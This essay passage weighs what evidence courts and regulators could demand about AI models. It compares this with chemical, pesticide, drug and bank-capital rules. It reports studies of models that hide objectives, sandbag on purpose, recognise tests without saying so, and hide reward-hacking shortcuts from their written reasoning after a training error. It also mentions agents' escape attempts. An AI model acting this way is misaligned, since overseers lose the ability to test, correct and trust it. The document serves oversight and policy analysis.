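Later audits have been less successful. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the same model. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many attempts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five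 models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which caused false alarms.

With success rates like these, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 42% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 6%. If it finds only 13%, the chance is still about 9%.

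Hubinger also points out that an auditing game tests the tools, not the developer's knowledge of its own model. Auditors who find most of the planted flaws have shown skill, but they have not yet examined the model on sale. A regulator could still use the game by giving weight to the opinion of a developer's auditors on that model only if they had found planted flaws at some minimum rate.

### What interpretability evidence supports now

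Some of the most useful recent tools translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that starts from two copies of the model. The first copy describes a snapshot of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

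Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. In a separate experiment, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model with a planted flaw, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

A jury might trust these descriptions too readily because they are in plain English. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so a description can be fluent and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, and a court should expect an expert witness to do the same. Suppose the tool's description of the patient's conversation included "user may have a seizure". The expert could replace the epilepsy drug with a vitamin and run the conversation again. If the new description still mentioned seizures,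 the original would be poor evidence that the chatbot had recognised the danger.

Anthropic's own interpretability team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, reports that the team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, which proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic bases some of its monitors for models in use on it.

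Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, explains that the team gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for problems on which it could measure progress. A law requiring a complete explanation before release would therefore demand something that two of the leading teams no longer make their main goal. Both teams still see some use for interpretability. Lindsey's team increasingly uses it to investigate why a model misbehaved, which is closer to what a court needs after an injury than to what a regulator needs before a release.

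The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that a percentage could mislead if a legislature required one instead, such as proof that the developer can explain 90% of its model. Researchers often tested these autoencoders by replacing a model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In an invented example, the model's error is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with that activity deleted and 2.5 with the reconstruction, so the researchers can report that they recovered 95% of the performance.

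Yet the remaining 5% can be most of what makes a model good. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Other researchers in the discussion agreed that the usual score was misleadingly high, though one cautioned that it is difficult to convert into computing power. Autoencoders may have improved, but a developer could still choose the scale that made its understanding look better.

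### What evaluation coverage is a percentage of

Evaluation coverage is hard to measure because, although anyone can count tests, someone has to decide how many possible cases to divide by. Suppose a chatbot's developer lists 30 seizure drugs, six lengths of conversation, ten kinds of user and 20 languages. That makes 36,000 combinations, so testing 9,000 of them gives 25% coverage. If somebody then points out that users can also upload a photograph of their prescription, the number of combinations doubles and coverage drops to 12.5%, although neither the chatbot nor the tests have changed.

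The developer could weight the combinations by how often they occur. If most users write in English about the same three drugs, a few hundred tests might cover most conversations. If it instead weighted them by how much harm a mistake would do, the same tests might cover very little, because the most dangerous case could be a rare drug in a badly translated conversation. All of these percentages would be honest, but a court can compare two developers' figures only if both used the same list of combinations. A developer that writes its own list can leave out whatever it would rather not test, much as a bank that measures its own risk can choose a convenient method.

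Any list of abilities to test for will miss dangers that come from combinations of abilities. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a model that can both recognise a test and deceive. Each ability might look manageable by itself, but together they let the model hide what it can do. The number of combinations grows much faster than anyone's budget for tests. The paper adds that trivial changes to the format of a question can alter a model's score. Two competent experts could therefore tell a jury different things about the same model.

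Developers already use the word "coverage" more narrowly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes coverage evaluations of its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Good results on those evaluations would not be evidence about seizure drugs.

### Why it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something

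Even many failed tests don't prove that a model lacks an ability, although one success proves that it has it. If a model fails to design a cyberattack, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. A developer can honestly report that ten experts tried for a month and failed, but this doesn't establish that the model can't do it.

Testers learn more by training the model on the task, as Hubinger recommends, but this can also fail. Trial-and-error training rewards a model when it succeeds, so if the model never attempts the dangerous task, there is nothing to reward and the ability stays hidden. Testers can avoid this problem by training the model on worked examples, which Hubinger considers much more reliable, but nobody can write examples for a task that no human knows how to perform.

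Test results about how a model chooses to behave are weaker when the model recognises the test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often said during tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this belief, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is a good example of using interpretability evidence to correct a test score, and a Google DeepMind researcher cites the work as an influence in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Opus 4.6 sometimes held the same belief without stating it, so testers who read only its answers and written reasoning could have missed it.

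Outside evaluators sometimes have to rely on the developer to rule such problems out. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A court could give such answers more weight than METR could, because it can make the people who wrote them testify under oath.

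### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

Hubinger's sliding scale works only if somebody can measure how capable a model is. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

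An earlier estimate shows how this uncertainty could make a law hard to apply. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and the completion times for the few very long tasks were often guessed rather than measured. If a statute had imposed its strictest duties on models with horizons above 24 hours, nobody could have said confidently whether those duties applied to Opus 4.6.

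METR has since added longer tasks, but these take people days to complete, so measuring how long humans need is expensive. Some work is also hard to grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. That result depends on the judgment of a few experts, and a company whose product was at stake could hire others who disagreed. A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by using the computing power used in training as its measure, as the EU and California do, but that is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

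### Google's accidental penalty

A regulator that cannot measure understanding directly may look for a visible sign of it, such as written reasoning that reveals what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that shows how such a sign can become unreliable. A training run was meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as getting a good score without properly doing the task, but the penalty was also mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

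Shortcuts that the model discussed openly in its reasoning soon fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that the training had worked far better than it had. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

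Google caught the problem because it could compare the model's reasoning with what the model did. A court would need the same comparison, and it would also need to know whether the developer had trained the model to produce clean reasoning. Courts are used to answering questions about conduct from documents and testimony. This one would be harder to answer if a law made clean reasoning a condition of release, because developers would then have a reason to train for it, and some might do so without meaning to deceive anyone.

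Written reasoning is becoming less informative even without such accidents. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A 2025 statute that relied on models' written reasoning might already need amending.

### What a court could check today

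Whether a court can check a developer's claim depends mostly on how specific the claim is. The table covers cases where the developer has kept a copy of the model as it was at the time and the court can order access to it.

| The developer's claim | What a court could do with it today |
|---|---|
| "We ran these tests before release and got these results." | Check it against the records and rerun the tests |
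| "In conversations like these, fewer than three in 1,000 answers are dangerous." | Check it with a fresh sample, if both sides accept that the sample is realistic |
| "We can predict when it will fail." | Check it on conversations that the developer has not seen |
| "It left out the warning because the patient mentioned a doctor." | Disprove it by experiment, or support it without fully proving it |
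| "Our auditors would have found a hidden objective." | Measure how often they find planted ones, which may be easier to find |
| "We tested 90% of the risks." | Nothing useful, unless the law supplies the list of risks |
| "The model cannot do this." | Disprove it with one success, or establish only that certain people tried and failed |
| "The model has no hidden aims." | Sometimes disprove it, but not confirm it |
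| "We understand our model." | Nothing, until somebody turns it into narrower claims |

The epilepsy case depends only on claims in the upper half of the table. The patient's expert can find out how often the chatbot writes such schedules, whether the developer's explanation holds up in an experiment, and what the developer tested before release. The case of Hubinger's deceptive model depends on the claim about hidden aims, so a developer would find it hardest to prove that it understood the danger that best justifies making understanding a condition of release.

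Outsiders without a court's powers can check less. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A judge could read the redacted pages in private, but would face the same uncertainty with less expertise.

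## Duties already scaled to knowledge in chemicals, drugs and banking

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and banks also have to make decisions about things nobody fully understands. Under their rules, a company that lacks evidence may be barred from selling its product, face tighter limits on its use, or have to hold more capital against losses.

### No data, no market

The EU's main chemicals law, a 2006 regulation known as REACH, requires manufacturers and importers to fill gaps in knowledge about their chemicals. Article 5, *No data, no market* (2014), bars companies from making or selling a chemical in the EU until they have registered it, where the law requires registration. Companies must generally register a chemical if they make or import at least a tonne of it a year. The registration must include safety data, and the law requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

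Scaling duties to tonnage resembles Hubinger's sliding scale, under which developers would have to show more for more capable models. But tonnage is much easier to measure than capability, because a regulator can check it against a company's sales records.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checks only that each file is complete. The law forbids it to judge the quality of the data at this stage, so a company with poor data can get a registration number and start selling. ECHA later examines some of the files in depth. The legal minimum was originally 5% of files, and the EU raised it to 20% in 2020.

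Many files have turned out to be poor. In 2018 the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, reported that ECHA had examined 1,952 registrations since 2008 and found important safety information missing in the vast majority. In 2017 alone, ECHA checked 222 files and asked for more information in 151 cases. These figures probably overstate the problem, because ECHA concentrated on chemicals that might be dangerous. But in 2019 the Forum reported that a German government study of high-volume chemicals had found that only 31% had compliant registrations.

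Companies usually produced the missing data once ECHA demanded it. Of the 1,442 evaluations ECHA had concluded, 1,235 ended with compliant information, according to slides from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). This suggests that companies could have obtained most of the missing knowledge earlier but had put it off.

The problem persists. In 2024 ECHA made 313 checks, again mostly on files it suspected had gaps, and sent companies 208 decisions requesting data, according to the National Law Review. EU Transition Pathways reports that ECHA's latest five-year review found that the files had improved, but many chemicals still await a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) adds that companies are slow to update their registrations.

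REACH still gives the public more data than Americans had in 1998, when a full set of basic data was public for only 7% of the country's high-volume chemicals. But a law that required AI developers to submit evidence of understanding could easily have the same weakness as REACH. If the regulator checked reports only for completeness, a developer could release its chatbot after submitting a long but nearly worthless one.

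### The tenfold safety factor for pesticides

American pesticide law lets a company sell a product despite gaps in the data, but normally tightens the limit on how much of it people may consume. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the EPA must add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children when it sets limits on pesticide residues in food. The margin allows for missing data and for the possibility that children are more sensitive than adults. The agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for children.

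Suppose a pesticide does not harm the most sensitive animals in a study at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The EPA normally divides that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The extra factor divides it by ten once more.

| | Without the extra factor | With the extra factor |
|---|---|---|
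| Harmless daily dose in animals | 10 mg per kg | 10 mg per kg |
| Divided by | 100 | 1,000 |
| Daily limit for people | 0.1 mg per kg | 0.01 mg per kg |
| Daily limit for a 15 kg child | 1.5 mg | 0.15 mg |

If such a child would take in 0.4 mg a day from food and water, that intake is well below the first limit but far above the second. The manufacturer can either stop selling the pesticide for use on some crops, or pay for the missing studies and ask the EPA to drop the factor. The manufacturer therefore loses sales by not knowing the risks, whereas it would save money by not knowing them if the rule counted only known risks.

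The factor can make a large difference. The EPA kept it for the insecticide chlorpyrifos because scientists were unsure whether low doses harmed children's developing brains. In 2020 the agency concluded that combined exposure from all the approved uses would be too high, but that it could allow the insecticide on 11 crops in certain regions. In many other cases, the EPA has judged the data good enough to remove the factor, and environmental groups complain that it does this too readily.

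A regulator could adapt the idea for chatbots. Suppose it normally required a developer to show that fewer than three in 1,000 conversations about medication produced a dangerous answer. A developer that had tested only short conversations might instead have to show a rate below three in 10,000. That would take about 10,000 short conversations without a dangerous answer instead of 1,000, so the developer might find it cheaper to test some long ones.

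But toxicologists have decades of experience with how much sensitivity varies between species and between people. Nobody has similar experience with how much worse a chatbot behaves in conversations its developer has not tested, so a factor of ten would be little more than a guess. The approach also relies on smaller doses being safer. Letting only a tenth as many customers use an AI agent might make an escape less likely, but it would not make one less harmful.

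### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Since 1962, American law has required a manufacturer to show that a new drug is safe and, through well-controlled trials, that it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot approve the drug without that evidence. But the manufacturer does not have to know how the drug works. If nobody knows the mechanism, the FDA's labelling rules require the manufacturer to say so on the label.

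The labels of levetiracetam, a common seizure drug, and lithium, which the FDA approved for mania in 1970, both list the drug's mechanism as unknown. Lithium has helped many people with bipolar disorder, and a law that required manufacturers to explain how their drugs work would have kept it from them.

Regulators can judge a drug without knowing how it works because a trial measures the outcome directly. Researchers might randomly assign 300 people with epilepsy to take the drug and 300 to take a dummy pill, without telling patients or doctors who gets which. If the first group has far fewer seizures, the drug is almost certainly the reason, because chance alone decided who took it.

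A convincing account of how a drug works can also lead to a wrong prediction about whether it helps patients. Doctors in the 1980s had reason to think that encainide and flecainide would save the lives of heart attack survivors, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as expected but more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients who took one of them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

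Interpretability evidence could mislead a regulator in a similar way. Researchers might find that a chatbot internally represents the danger of stopping a seizure drug and conclude that it will warn patients, but they would need to read its answers to find out whether it does. For a chatbot that gives ordinary medical advice, the history of drug approval is a good argument for requiring evidence about outcomes and making evidence about the mechanism optional.

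The comparison is weaker for AI models in general. A levetiracetam tablet sold today contains the same molecule that patients took in trials in the 1990s. A chatbot's developer may retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools several times a year, and any of these changes could make earlier test results unreliable.

The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions and doses. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but a chatbot's uses are far more varied. Its users can ask about seizure drugs, tax returns and computer viruses, and no trial could cover all of that. A developer could seek approval for one use, such as answering questions about medication, and have the model decline other requests, but the product would be much less useful.

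Most importantly, some AI models, unlike drugs, can recognise when they are being tested. The drug precedent therefore does little to address Hubinger's worry about deceptive models.

Even drug trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval, and manufacturers sometimes withdraw a drug that has been on sale for years. An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers could watch for harm more closely than a drug company can.

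### How bank capital rises when a model fails

Banks must fund part of their business with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their trading requires, and have raised the requirement for banks whose models turn out to be wrong.

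Each day, the model estimates the bank's value at risk, the loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in 100. If the model's figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, the loss counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have two or three exceptions. Comparing the model's estimates with the actual results is called backtesting.

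The Basle (now Basel) Committee writes standards that countries put into their own law. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors should respond to exceptions, which are days when a bank's losses exceed its model's value at risk. The bank must hold capital of at least its average ten-day value at risk multiplied by a number that depends on its exceptions in the past year. The committee's newer standard, *Internal models approach*, halves the multipliers but applies them to a different measure of loss, so it does not necessarily halve the capital that banks need.

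| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the newer standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The committee used three zones because no single cut-off would separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year through bad luck. A model whose estimates cover only 97% of days, instead of 99%, has a 13% chance of staying in the green zone. A bank in the yellow zone can therefore try to show that its model is sound, but it bears the burden of proof. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, because an accurate model would reach ten exceptions in only about three years in 10,000.

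Under the 1996 rules, a bank with an average ten-day value at risk of $100 million needs $300 million of capital if it has three exceptions. With seven, it needs $365 million unless it persuades its supervisor otherwise, and with 12 it needs $400 million.

Now suppose the bank's model gives a figure of only $80 million when the true figure is $100 million. The bank starts with $240 million of capital, $60 million less than it should have. If its trading results follow a bell curve, it can expect about eight exceptions over the next year. Its multiplier then rises to 3.75, which brings its required capital to $300 million (3.75 times $80 million), the amount it should have held from the start. The penalty ends the saving but does not charge the bank for the time it held too little capital. The bank's main reason to be honest may be that the supervisor can ban a badly flawed model.

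### Whether banks understated their risks

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks exploit that delay. They collected 497 quarterly observations of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model would average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, apparently because they were overstating their risks. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, they averaged 1.52.

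A shock that surprised every bank could explain the crisis figure, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter, allowing for each bank's usual record. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' stake) fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They roughly estimate that a bank would have that many more exceptions if it understated its risk by about 20%, as in the example above. The banks whose estimates proved too low were those short of capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate.

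The researchers also looked at banks close to the yellow zone. A bank heading into the zone faces extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, while those with three or fewer averaged 0.28. This comparison is less convincing, because a bank with a poor model would have more exceptions both before and after. The higher group also had only 24 observations.

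Most of the effect came from the crisis, so the banks' figures were least reliable when regulators needed them most. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept their full controls, they could no longer detect the effect. Banks may understate their risks only when capital is very scarce. Alternatively, weak banks' models may have performed especially badly in the crisis, though the researchers think this unlikely because banks updated their models often.

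The evidence on loans is stronger. Rules introduced in 2007 let large banks set the capital they held against loans using their own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Supervisors approved the models behind these estimates one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not others.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks that had lent to the same company in the same year. Their estimates of the company's chance of default were 22% to 29% lower where the estimates affected the bank's capital requirement, enough to reduce that requirement by about 12% to 18%.

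For the safest group of borrowers, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than reported.

Behn and colleagues cannot rule out an innocent explanation for part of the gap. A bank whose model happens to be too optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so optimistic estimates would be overrepresented. But this would not easily explain the interest rates, or why banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, similarly found that among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower,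 those with less capital reported lower risks.

Supervisors had approved all the German models in advance and still did not stop the understatement. They would have found it hard to detect from a single model's results. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers in the safest group. At the reported rate, about one would default every eight years. At the actual rate, about one would default every year on average, but roughly one year in three would still pass without a default. Trading models are easier to check because they produce a new result every working day.

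### What regulators changed

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could gain from optimistic models. It raised the minimum default risk that a bank may assign to a borrower, and gave banks less freedom in making their estimates. A further limit, which countries are phasing in, prevents a bank from using its own models to cut its total capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The same year, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that included more than 200 on-site examinations. These changes reduce the reward for understating risk, but they also penalise a bank whose loans really are unusually safe.

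Basel Committee rules now require tests of each trading desk as well as the whole bank, so accurate results at one desk no longer mask errors at another. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the one-in-100 level must use the standard method, which does not rely on the bank's model. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce its estimate or its trading result.

### Backtesting a chatbot

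Critics of known-risk rules worry that they encourage firms to avoid learning about risks. The rule on missing figures has the opposite effect. It counts a missing record as a bad day, so a bank gains nothing by losing the record of one. Under a similar rule, if a chatbot developer promised 1,000 test conversations and could produce only 900, the missing 100 would count as failures.

The systems differ in how well regulators can check a company's evidence and in what happens when it is missing:

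| | Outcome to check against | Independent check | Cost of missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in the EU | Slow illnesses that are hard to trace | ECHA examines a minority of files in depth | No sale, but a poor file can pass the first check |
| Pesticides on American food | Mostly harm to animals in studies | The EPA judges the data | Normally a limit ten times stricter |
| Drugs | Patients' health in trials | The FDA reviews the trials | No approval |
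| Banks' trading | Profit or loss every day | Supervisors compare it with the model | Missing days count as exceptions |
| Banks' loans | Defaults, which are rare among safe borrowers | Supervisors approve the models | The bank must use the standard method |

Companies could game the rules most easily where outcomes were slow or rare and the regulator relied on information the companies submitted. Advance approval was not enough to prevent this for bank loans, and neither was a ban on selling unregistered chemicals. A daily count of exceptions made banks' trading models easier to check, but the penalty was too small and came too late to remove the temptation to game the rules.

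Chatbots produce results even faster than trading desks. Suppose a developer forecasts that its chatbot will give a dangerous answer in no more than 1% of conversations about seizure drugs, but the true figure is 3%. If a regulator ran 250 conversations and applied the bank zones, the chatbot would have a 13% chance of staying in the green zone, the same as the bank model that covers only 97% of days. With 1,000 conversations and a cut-off set in the same way, the chance would fall below 1%. A developer in the yellow or red zone might have to carry more liability insurance, or block these questions until it had corrected the model.

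The regulator would have to choose the test conversations, because a developer could pick easy ones, whereas a bank cannot choose how markets move tomorrow. The regulator would also need to set penalties high enough to take back whatever the developer had gained from an optimistic forecast before the test.

This approach would not work for an AI agent that might attack a water utility. The developer could forecast a very low risk and be right for years by luck, as a bank can with its safest borrowers. The first event to show that the forecast was wrong could be a catastrophe. A regulator could count near misses instead, such as attempts to escape during tests, but an agent that recognised the tests might make no such attempts.
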